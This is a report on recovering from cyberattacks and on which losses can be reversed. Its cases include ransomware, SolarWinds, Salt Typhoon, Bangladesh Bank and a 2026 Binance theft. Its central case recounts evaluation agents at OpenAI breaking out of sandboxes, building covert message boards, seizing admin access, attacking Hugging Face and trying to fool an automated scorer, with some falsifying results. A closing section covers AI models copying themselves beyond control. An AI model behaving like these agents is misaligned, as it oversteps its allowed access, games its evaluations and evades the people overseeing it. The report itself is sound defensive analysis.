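Disk encryption complicated recovery from the CrowdStrike outage. A locked machine needed a recovery key before anyone could repair it, and an organisation that stored its keys on a crashed server had to repair that server first. If that server's disk was also locked and its key was stored only on the server itself, the organisation could not start the repairs.

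In a circular dependency, restoring a system requires something that is unavailable until that system is restored. Hospitals can create these loops without noticing. The directory may run on a server that technicians can enter only with a directory account, or the recovery plan may sit on the file server that it explains how to restore. Staff can find loops by listing what each system needs to start and tracing those needs until the chain ends or returns to where it began. To break a loop, they need a starting point outside it, such as a printed plan and a separate emergency password in a safe.

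People improvise starting points when they have not prepared any. Maersk's employees coordinated through WhatsApp groups on their own phones, and Banks had an assistant copy phone numbers onto a sheet of paper. The British Library's crisis team also held its first meeting on WhatsApp. These workarounds worked because the phone networks were still up.

An attack on a whole region could remove that support. To restart a power grid after a complete blackout, engineers have to coordinate power stations and substations over telecoms networks, which run on batteries when the grid is down. If the batteries last six hours and restarting the grid takes ten, the phones fail before the engineers finish, which slows them further. Batteries that lasted twelve hours would prevent this, as would a radio network with its own generators. A hospital's generator has a similar weakness, because it needs diesel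 and the pumps at the fuel depot need electricity.

Some repairs are delayed because nobody has the necessary part in stock. Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order. In recent years, utilities have often waited two years or more for one. If an attack destroyed 12 transformers and the grid had four suitable spares, eight sites would depend on rerouted power or go without until replacements arrived, however many repair crews were available. If utilities order spares before an attack, the wait does little harm, but spares are expensive, and one built for a particular site may not fit another.

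### How far AI tools shorten restoration

AI agents could speed up several steps. They can search logs for the earliest trace of an intruder, compare restored records with older copies, and rewrite the kind of obsolete software that delayed the British Library's recovery. They cannot deliver servers, and people may not want them to decide which patient records to accept as correct.

The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up recovery. Suppose a team takes five days to restore an organisation, with three spent on software work and two on deliveries, physical repairs and decisions. If AI makes the software work fifty times faster, the total falls to just over two days. The last organisation in the queue of 1,000 victims then recovers after a little over eight weeks instead of 20.

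Evidence from real incidents on whether AI tools speed up recovery is thin and mostly indirect. In Sophos's surveys, the average recovery time fell from five weeks in the 2024 report to three weeks in 2025 and stayed there in 2026. The share of victims recovering within a week rose by three percentage points in the last year, while the average cost of recovery, excluding ransoms, rose by 11% to $1.7 million. AI tools may have helped some victims, but they had not produced a large overall improvement by early 2026. Their effect can't be separated from changes in the attacks using the survey data, which also don't cover models released since then.

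Using AI also adds to what an organization has to restore. In *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Slater-Robins (2026) lists models, the data they draw on, prompts, settings and outside services. Customers cannot restore some of these themselves. In early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours. A hospital that planned to use AI from one of these companies for its recovery, with another's as the fallback, could have lost both at once. To avoid that, it could keep an open-weight model on an offline machine next to its backups and include it in restoration drills.

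## Removing an intruder who may still be inside

An intruder who has spent weeks in the hospital's network may have several ways to return. Restoring systems closes only those on the machines that staff happen to rebuild, so staff also have to close the rest to evict the intruder.

### Ways back in

| Way back | Why restoration leaves it open | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied credentials | The intruder keeps the password or key on another computer | Changing every credential the intruder could have read |
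| Infected backups | Staff reinstall the intruder's program themselves | Restoring only the data, onto freshly installed programs |
| Altered firmware, the software stored in a device's own chips | It survives when staff wipe or replace the disk | Rewriting the firmware from outside, or replacing the device |
| Tampered build process | Each new version of a program already contains the intruder's code | Rebuilding the build system and everything it produced |

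Credentials are hard to deal with because some can create others. In a Windows network, the account directory uses a master key to certify logins. An intruder with a copy of that key can forge a login for any user, even one who has just changed their password. Administrators have to change the master key twice, because the directory also accepts the previous one.

Staff also have to cut the intruder off before they change credentials, and then make the changes from a machine they trust. If they change passwords while the intruder can still get into a machine that handles them, the intruder can read the new ones, as the attacker in the simulated company did.

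Investigators who search separately for each of an intruder's ways back in rarely find them all. If there are ten, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each, they will find all ten only 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, they would need a 99% chance of finding each one. Rebuilding every machine the intruder could have reached avoids much of this problem, because it erases hidden programs without staff having to find them.

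### Checking a system with tools the intruder may have changed

Rebuilding a system may not remove an intruder if the tools that staff rebuild it with are compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture. His example was a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs. The attack has three steps.

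1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a second password that the attacker knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the resulting binary, and deletes both changes from the source.

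From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean, yet every login program accepts the attacker's password. Recompiling does not help, because the infected compiler inserts the backdoor again. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same trick would work in any program that handles other programs, including the tools investigators use to look for intruders.

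David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this attack. Investigators compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, the final binary should match the suspect one exactly, and a difference reveals tampering. The unrelated compiler can have other flaws, as long as it does not contain the same hidden changes.

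Most organisations rely on simpler versions of this independence. They examine a suspect disk from a different computer and check programs against digital fingerprints stored where the intruder could not alter them. Both methods depend on the supplier's original being clean. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, learned that intruders had hidden a backdoor in its updates while the company was building them. SolarWinds had digitally signed the infected updates and sent them to as many as 18,000 customers. A customer who wiped a server and reinstalled one of those versions would have put the intruders' code back.

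### Replacing devices instead of patching them

Barracuda sells a device that filters an organisation's email. In May 2023 it discovered that intruders were exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the device, and it sent out a fix the next day. The intruders had been using the flaw since at least October 2022, and the fix did not remove what they had already installed. On 6 June Barracuda told affected customers to replace their devices immediately, whatever patches they had applied. In August the FBI called the patches ineffective and said it considered every affected device compromised.

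Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, linked the intruders to China and found that they had responded to the fix by installing new ways to keep their access. On a small share of devices, they hid a program in the saved settings, so a customer who loaded those settings onto a new device could have infected it.

Replacement was practical because each device did one job and customers could manage briefly without it. A telecoms company cannot do the same with thousands of routers that carry live calls.

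### An eviction that nobody could confirm

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, broke into telecoms networks around the world. It copied call records and, for a small number of targets, the content of calls and messages. In December 2024 a White House official said the group had breached nine US telecoms companies, and CISA could not predict when the companies would be rid of the intruders. By the end of that month AT&T said it detected no such activity in its networks, and Verizon said it had contained the intrusion.

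In July 2025, Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, described the group as largely contained and dormant in the networks, which falls short of removing it. That December, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the hackers were still inside.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the group used valid credentials and changed settings on routers, where few companies run detection software. Suppose investigators think there is an even chance the intruder is still present, and their search would find a remaining intruder 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the intruder remains is still about 17%. Repeating the search with the same tools may add little, because an intruder missed by the first search would probably be missed by the next.

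In August 2025, US agencies and their foreign partners issued an advisory recommending that defenders work out the full extent of a compromise before removing anything, then remove everything at once. Partial measures can alert the intruder, who may switch to a route the defenders have not found. However, the intruder can keep spying during the investigation.

### Reinfection after a hasty recovery

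Ransomware victims have stronger reasons to hurry, because their services are down. In 2021 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described an organisation that paid a ransom of nearly £6.5 million and decrypted its files, but did not investigate how the attackers had got in. Less than two weeks later the same attackers returned by the same route and encrypted the files again, and the organisation paid again.

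In 2022, Sophos reported that three ransomware gangs had attacked a car-parts supplier within two weeks. The third attacked while staff were still restoring data after the first two. All three had used the same misconfigured remote access.

These two cases don't show how often a hasty recovery fails. In a 2024 survey by the security company Cybereason, 78% of organisations that had paid a ransom were attacked again, but fewer than half of those blamed the same attackers. Even a victim that has completely removed the original intruder can be attacked again because it is known to pay or because its defences remain weak.

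How long to investigate before restoring services depends on the chance of reinfection. Suppose a hospital can restore its services after three days, or take six days and cut the chance of reinfection to 10%. Each reinfection adds another 15 days of downtime. The slower option causes 7.5 days of downtime on average. The faster one causes less only if its chance of reinfection is below 30%, and the hospital will rarely know that number. It can avoid part of this trade-off by restoring the emergency department's systems first on a separate network, while investigators continue working on the rest.

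### How OpenAI's agents took over a shared service

An incident between May and July 2026 tested eviction against AI agents. It involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations.

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran with their usual safeguards off, in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. But many sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

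According to OpenAI, the trouble began earlier, in training, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the shared service on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the notes grew into an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents were also using the service to reach the internet. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service and created a hidden account there.

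OpenAI had several chances to notice. One team saw some of the message-board activity and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. The agents' heavy use brought the service down late on 4 July.

### A rebuild that held for two days

While repairing the outage, responders found the hidden account and altered settings. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. They also removed the shared password from new workloads and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. According to an OpenAI conference talk described in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), staff also deleted the agents' messages.

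The new barriers stopped three early attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which stored messages in the names of folders.

The clean-up closed the routes that responders had found but left in place a service to which agents in separate sandboxes could all write. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that posting on the new board required only the permissions needed to install packages. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise how significant the board was. They repaired a compromised server but did not treat the communication between agents as something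 to remove.

The models were another reason. OpenAI reports that the agents that built the new board ran on an internal research model trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. During training, the model was sometimes rewarded for probing its surroundings and for collaborating through improvised channels, which reinforced both habits. Rebuilding the server could not remove these habits from the model's weights, so they returned when OpenAI restarted the tests. The evidence does not show how much the training contributed, because agents without it might also have found the folder names.

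Impossible tasks also sustained the motive. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied more than 1,000 transcripts and a copy of the board. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

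Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make an impossible task look solved. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Without those transcripts, Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions.

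The agents entered through Hugging Face's system for processing datasets, using flaws in its software and credentials that its users had exposed online. They first ran their own commands there on 11 July and gained administrator-level control across several clusters (groups of machines that share work) less than 13 hours later. They ran code on 41 production machines, collected credentials for many internal services, and copied four private code repositories.

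### Hugging Face's clean-up

Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. It closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then replaced other credentials as a precaution.

To decide what to replace, the company had to know what the agents had touched. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reconstructs 17,613 actions, too many to work through by hand, so staff analysed them with AI. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in its logs inside the company.

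The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Staff found the rest after working out how the agents had encoded them. If Hugging Face had replaced only those found by the simple search, the other three quarters would have stayed usable. The agents had also obtained a key for signing identity tokens that they could use to make new credentials, so replacing stolen tokens would not have been enough.

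The amount that Hugging Face rebuilt is less certain. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article from The Register, puts it at about a third of the company's infrastructure, citing a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with input from Hugging Face. The company's own first disclosure mentions rebuilt machines but gives no share. The agents had not necessarily controlled everything that was rebuilt. They had left code from the hacking test across the systems, and staff struggled to tell this code apart from programs built to hide an intruder, so staff rebuilt wherever they were in doubt.

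The public summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. Hugging Face also faced Thompson's problem, because the agents had gained permission to change its source code. Staff reviewed the code for unauthorised changes and compared published software with its expected fingerprints. noze reports that they found no tampering.

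Hugging Face's success was partly due to luck. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and they do not know why so many stopped at once. Activity fell sharply a day before the security team cut off access. Hugging Face also could not stop the attack at its source, because it did not know whose agents they were.

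### OpenAI's second clean-up

OpenAI did not know either, and its models kept running. On 13 July, agents took over the rebuilt package service through another unknown flaw and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a stored copy of that key, with code for using it, in a part of the service that anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI notes that they did not need a program hidden in the service, because they could create new credentials at any time. These agents and the ones that left the key belonged to separate tests, so ending the earlier runs had not closed this way back in.

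An alert came at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and took full control of a machine. The next day responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. They later removed the package service from the research environment.

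That day OpenAI also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI reported shutting down all workloads that used the model family by 23 July, but found another version running on 29 July, six days later. It could find every running copy because they were on computers it controlled, which would not be true of an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

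| Clean-up | What it restored | What remained | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5–6 July | The package service, with new restrictions | Shared storage that agents could write to; the models' habits | Responders treated the problem as a compromised server |
| Hugging Face, from 13 July | Machines, credentials and control of its clusters | Copies of data outside the company; the agents' source | Both were beyond its reach |
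| OpenAI, 19–29 July | Control of its research systems, without the package service | Stolen material on public websites | The agents had already posted it |

### What nobody could take back

The companies could replace servers and cancel credentials that strangers had seen, but they could not recall copied data. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with hacking tests. That count excludes the four code repositories, which were Hugging Face's own. Some of the private test material ended up in public storage.

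The extent of the copying became clearer in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how investigators followed links the agents had created with a public link-shortening service and joined the fragments stored in them. They recovered more than 80,000 of the agents' scripts and messages, some containing Hugging Face credentials and other sensitive data. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services but did not know about this list of links, although it said the contents duplicated material it already had.

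By then the credentials were useless because Hugging Face had cancelled them in July, so its clean-up had worked even though it had not found every copy. Cancellation cannot protect source code or private test answers, which keep their value to whoever has them. Hugging Face can change its internal network, which would make copied details of it less useful, but it still asked the investigators to withhold those details.

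### Limits of the case

The agents were trying to get test scores, which made them easier to evict than an intruder determined to stay. Red Sky Alliance reports that they often left behind the keys to their own encrypted files, which helped investigators. Wijk and colleagues did find small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but the reasoning they read was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. An agent trying to fool people would have focused on the records responders relied on.

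The case provides even less evidence about recovery from deliberate destruction. The destructive commands reported at Hugging Face were dry runs, which list what a command would delete without deleting anything. Neither company had to rebuild from backups that an attacker had tried to destroy, so the incident tested eviction much more than restoration.

Most of the evidence on the clean-ups comes from the two companies, which have reason to present their responses well. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response or repairs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it made that judgement with hindsight.

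*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the incident was an ordinary failure to isolate hostile code. In Horatau's account, OpenAI placed models trained to hack next to a shared service with network access, and any competent intruder could have exploited it. This explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they were hard to remove, since later agents inherited messages, stolen keys and trained habits from agents that had already stopped running.

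## What makes an attacker's gain irreversible

Hugging Face could make its stolen credentials worthless by cancelling them, but it could not do that for its stolen source code. Four questions distinguish reversible gains from irreversible ones.

1. Can anyone rebuild the earlier state at all?
2. Does the defender still hold the means to rebuild it, such as backups, spare parts, money and trained staff?
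3. Can the defender finish before the attacker's next step?
4. Can the attacker keep the benefit while the defender recovers?

A gain is at least partly irreversible if the answer to any of the first three questions is "no" or the answer to the last is "yes." An intruder who scrambles the hospital's calendar gains nothing lasting if staff have a backup. If the intruder has also destroyed the backups, staff can only phone patients and reconstruct what they remember. A directory of accounts can always be rebuilt, but a nine-day rebuild like Maersk's comes too late if an intruder needs two days to copy everything the directory protects.

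An attacker's gain is irreversible when the defender cannot stop them from benefiting from what they took. An intruder gains nothing from keeping a cancelled password, but copied psychiatric notes stay useful to them even though the hospital still has the originals.

Most attackers' gains fall somewhere between reversible and irreversible, and where they fall often depends on laws and organisations as much as on physics. For example, a bank balance is an entry in somebody's records, so a theft can be undone if whoever keeps the records is able and willing to change them.

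### The Bangladesh Bank transfers

In February 2016, hackers inside the systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of its reserves. According to the Bangladesh Post's *$81m seized from Philippine bank over Bangladesh Bank heist* (2025), they tried to move about $1 billion and succeeded with $101 million. Most of the rest stayed in New York through luck. The address of a Philippine bank branch in some orders included the word "Jupiter", which matched a name on a US sanctions list, so staff held those orders for closer review.

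Of the stolen money, $20 million went to a bank in Sri Lanka, which returned it (The Financial Express, *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank*, 2025). A bank along the route had become suspicious because the order misspelled "foundation". The other $81 million reached four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila.

The thieves timed the theft around days when the banks were closed. Friday is part of the weekend in Bangladesh, the New York bank closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. A request to stop the payments was waiting when RCBC reopened on Tuesday, but most of the money left the accounts that day, and much of it went to casinos. The casinos had no duty to report the money because Philippine money-laundering law did not cover them until 2017.

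Philippine authorities recovered $15 million from a casino owner, but about $66 million is still missing, according to the Daily Observer. Investigators can trace money without recovering it. The Philippine Department of Finance said a Senate inquiry had traced $17 million to a remittance firm, but the size of the remaining loss implies that little or none of it came back.

Court rulings have not recovered the rest of the money stolen from Bangladesh Bank. A US federal court dismissed the bank's case against RCBC in 2022 for lack of jurisdiction. In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of all $81 million, but The New Nation reported that investigators could not say when they would collect it, or whether RCBC had acknowledged the order.

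Bangladesh lost about 7% of what the thieves tried to steal, but about 80% of what reached Manila. The transfers all began as the same kind of payment order, and their outcomes depended on who held the money when somebody objected.

### The Binance theft

Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that APT38, the North Korean hacking group that carried out the 2016 Bangladesh theft, later split into several arms. The FBI and Binance blame one of them, TraderTraitor, for the far larger theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. North Korea denies involvement.

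Part of the stolen funds was in stablecoins, tokens that companies issue and keep at one dollar. The issuers can block any address from moving them. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of its tokens in 30 minutes and that Circle froze $1.1 billion. Until recently, Circle froze tokens only after a court order, which could come too late to matter.

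Suppose a thief holds $2.6 billion in stablecoins and can swap $40 million a minute into a currency that nobody can freeze. A freeze after 30 minutes saves $1.4 billion. After 65 minutes the thief has swapped everything, so even a court that acted within a day, which is very fast, would be too late.

Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze stolen coins. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reported that 18,270 bitcoin were stolen, worth about $1.4 billion at the time, and that none were frozen. It compared the 44% frozen overall with the roughly 3% recovered after the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. Faster action explains only part of that difference, because the Bybit thieves took mainly ether, the Ethereum network's currency, which has no issuer either.

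The thieves have meanwhile been moving what they kept. In *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters reported estimates that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, an exchange that does not check its customers' identities, though some funds may have passed through twice. Another $342 million went through a service that mixes coins from many owners to hide their origin. The FBI had asked THORChain's operators to block the thieves' addresses.

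Freezing stolen coins does not necessarily return them to their owner. White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, explains that a stablecoin issuer can destroy frozen tokens and create new ones for the victim. Other systems can only refuse to process the thief's transactions, which leaves the coins in a wallet that only the thief can open. White expects some of the money to end up out of reach of both Binance and North Korea, so that Binance loses more than North Korea gains.

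Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026) reported that a court had told 18 companies to keep stolen tokens locked. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) reported that over $2.9 billion had been frozen, seized or returned by 23 November, and announced a suit to forfeit $1.1 billion of it. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance is also using court orders to pursue the bitcoin. An order can bind a company or person who handles the coins, but it cannot make the Bitcoin network move them.

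Whether the theft is reversible also depends on whose loss one counts. Binance announced on 12 November that it had replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, so its customers recovered in two weeks. But Binance has still lost billions, and North Korea can spend whatever it launders. The full $6.3 billion is about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output, so even a fraction would be a windfall.

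### Reversing a theft by agreement

In 2016 Ethereum's users reversed a theft that their system treated as final. The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the network, had raised about $150 million in ether. The program paid out money before recording the withdrawal. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to request another payment before each one finished, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million.

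The fund's own rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could withdraw it. On 20 July most of the network switched to the new version, a change known as a fork. Some users refused because they believed nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger, and they kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the stolen coins on that version, where they were worth several million dollars.

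The reversal worked because the coins had not moved. If the attacker had already sold them, the fork would have taken money from the buyers. It also reduced the network's credibility, a loss that larger networks have been less willing to accept. After thieves took about 7,000 bitcoin from Binance in 2019, its chief executive considered asking for a rewrite of Bitcoin's recent history, then dropped the idea because it would damage trust in Bitcoin.

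Smaller networks do intervene after thefts. In October 2022, thieves took about $100 million through BNB Chain, a network closely tied to Binance. Its operators halted the network, and Fortune (2022) gave an early estimate that $7 million had been frozen. Forkast reported that users would vote on whether to freeze the stolen funds. After the 2026 theft, the 12-member security council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, used emergency powers to move some of the stolen coins without the thieves' key. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, valued the moved coins at $30 million.

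Reversing the theft required signatures from nine of the twelve council members. An intruder who stole nine members' keys could use the same power to move honest users' money, so the power to reverse thefts must itself be defended, much like a hospital's administrator accounts.

### Copied secrets

Unlike stolen money, a stolen secret can be returned while other copies remain. In 2018 an intruder copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish company that provided psychotherapy. Two years later, a blackmailer demanded about €450,000 in bitcoin from the company. When it did not pay, the blackmailer published patients' records in batches and then emailed patients, demanding about €200 from each. The breach affected around 33,000 people.

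Vastaamo never lost its own records, so backups could not have helped. The company went bankrupt in 2021. A Finnish court convicted a man in 2024 and sentenced him to prison, but that did not make the patients' therapy notes private again.

Paying does not reliably help either. When British police took over the servers of the LockBit ransomware gang in February 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted. Even a gang that deletes its own copy may already have shared the files. If five people hold copies and each independently has a 90% chance of deleting theirs, the chance that all five do is 59%, and the victim has no way to check.

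Secrets differ in how long they stay valuable. A merger plan is worth stealing only until the companies announce the merger, while leaked therapy notes can hurt a patient for life. A thief who copies encrypted notes without the key gains almost nothing at first, but can keep the copy in case someone steals the key or finds a better way to break the encryption.

### Physical damage and death

The cost of a damaged object is a poor guide to whether the loss is permanent. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers widely attribute to the US and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant spin at destructive speeds. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them within months because it could build more. Power transformers take far longer to replace unless the utility already has a spare.

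In March 2018, a storage tank at a fertility clinic in Cleveland warmed up over a weekend while its remote alarm was off, destroying more than 4,000 frozen eggs and embryos. The clinic could replace the tank, but some of the patients could not produce more eggs. This was an accident, but an intruder who could switch off an alarm and a cooling system might cause the same loss.

No defender can reverse a death, however fast or well resourced. This includes the deaths of patients during hospital outages as well as those an attacker causes on purpose. Binance's compensation gave its customers back what they had lost, but compensation from courts or insurers can't do that for a bereaved family.

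### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have an argument for taking extra care over irreversible losses that does not depend on risk aversion. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, about whether to develop a natural area. Development permanently destroys the wilderness, so if better information is on its way, there is value in waiting and using it to decide whether to build. Claude Henry showed in the same year that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often.

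Suppose the hospital keeps frozen tumour samples from 1,000 patients who have since died, and could run a $10 million study on them. There is a 20% chance that a new laboratory method works. If it does, the study is worth $40 million, and if not, it is worth nothing.

If the hospital had to decide this year, it would expect to lose money:

0.2 × $40 million − $10 million = −$2 million

It would cancel the study, and the samples would seem to have no value. But suppose a trial elsewhere will show next year whether the method works. The hospital can then run the study only if it does:

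0.2 × ($40 million − $10 million) = $6 million

An attack that destroys the samples this year therefore costs the hospital their option value, $6 million on average, even though the hospital's best plan today doesn't use them. If such an attack has a 5% chance of happening this year, preventing it is worth up to $300,000, whereas an estimate based on today's plan would justify spending nothing.

Now suppose the hospital could replace the samples for $1 million. It would do so only if the trial succeeded, so losing them would cost $200,000 on average, and preventing the attack would be worth $10,000. The thirtyfold difference comes entirely from whether the hospital can replace the samples.

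An irreversible loss deserves more prevention than the usual estimate of its expected cost suggests. That estimate values an asset only by its current use, while a complete one would also include the option value of keeping the asset available for decisions that nobody has made yet.

If the trial never reports, the hospital learns nothing by waiting, and the option value in this example is zero. Spending on prevention can also be irreversible. The economist Robert Pindyck has pointed out that money spent on environmental protection is hard to recover if the danger proves small, which is a reason to delay. A hospital that can rent a monitored freezer for a year has less reason to delay than one that must build a new laboratory.

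### How far to take the extra caution

Critics can reply that most large losses are partly reversible. Most of the money in the Bangladesh case was stopped or returned, and nearly half the funds stolen from Binance were frozen within weeks. A defender who treats every loss as final has to protect everything equally, which is complete coverage. If the hospital divides $2 million equally among 2,000 machines, it has $1,000 for each. If it can identify the 20 machines that hold something irreplaceable, it can spend $50,000 on each and still have about $500 for each of the rest.

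The reply is right about priorities, but partial recovery offers little reassurance. The thieves who stole from Binance still had more than $3 billion, and Bangladesh owes much of its luck to a street name. A defender should count on a reversal only if somebody has the authority to make it, has practised doing so, and can act faster than the attacker.

Defenders can also change the answers to the four questions in advance, which is often cheaper than keeping every intruder out. An exchange that holds large withdrawals for a day gives its staff time to cancel a theft, as the DAO's waiting period did by accident, though honest customers have to wait too. A hospital can delete old notes that it doesn't need for legal reasons or patient care, so that intruders can't steal them. It can also split tumour samples between two buildings with separate power and alarms.

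| Gain | What can be restored | What cannot | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins from Binance | Most of the frozen tokens, by reissue | Tokens swapped before the freeze | How fast the issuer acts |
| Bitcoin from Binance | Customers' balances, at Binance's expense | The coins, unless a holder gives them up | Whether they reach someone a court can bind |
| Bangladesh Bank's money | Transfers that banks stopped or returned | Most of what reached Manila | Who held it when somebody objected |
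| Ether from the DAO | Investors' ether on the new version | The attacker's coins on Ethereum Classic | A waiting period and users' agreement |
| Copied passwords | Control of the accounts | Whatever the intruder did before the change | Whether staff find every stolen credential |
| Copied therapy notes | Nothing, since the owner still has them | Patients' privacy | Whether the copy is readable |
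| Wrecked equipment | The equipment | Output lost in the meantime | Spares and manufacturing time |
| Unique samples | The freezer | The samples | Whether a second set exists elsewhere |
| A life | Nothing | The life | Prevention alone |

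## Regaining control of an AI that has copied itself

Unlike copied therapy notes, a copied AI model can act. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. OpenAI could shut down its agents because they ran on its own computers, but a copy elsewhere would keep running.

### Why one surviving copy matters

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce. Having a large model train its own successor is still too expensive, but copying the weights is cheap and exact. Because the copies are identical, deleting one leaves the others with everything it had.

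Suppose an AI has made 500 copies, and defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding and deleting each one. They have a 0.7% chance of deleting them all, and on average five survive. If every copy then makes another each hour, there are 500 again within seven hours.

A copy can also lie dormant. A file that nobody is running sends no messages and uses no computing power, so a lack of activity is only weak evidence that no copy exists. If investigators think there is a 50% chance that a dormant copy remains, and that such a copy would have a 90% chance of staying inactive for a month, then a month without activity lowers their estimate only to 47%.

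If an AI copies itself exactly, a cloud company that knows the copied file's digital fingerprint can search its storage for matches. The search fails if the AI has encrypted or altered the file.

### What a copy needs to run

A running copy needs computers with suitable chips, electricity, a network connection if it is to affect anything beyond its own machine, and money or stolen access to get these. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and it runs on two data-centre chips that together cost $5–8 an hour to rent. Running one copy all year would cost about $44,000–70,000. Smaller Qwen models need only one older chip, at $1–2 an hour.

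An AI would need an account, a means of payment and often proof of identity to rent chips. The alternative is to break into machines that already have chips. Air and colleagues note that few servers reachable from the internet have them, although the number is growing.

### How well models replicate in tests

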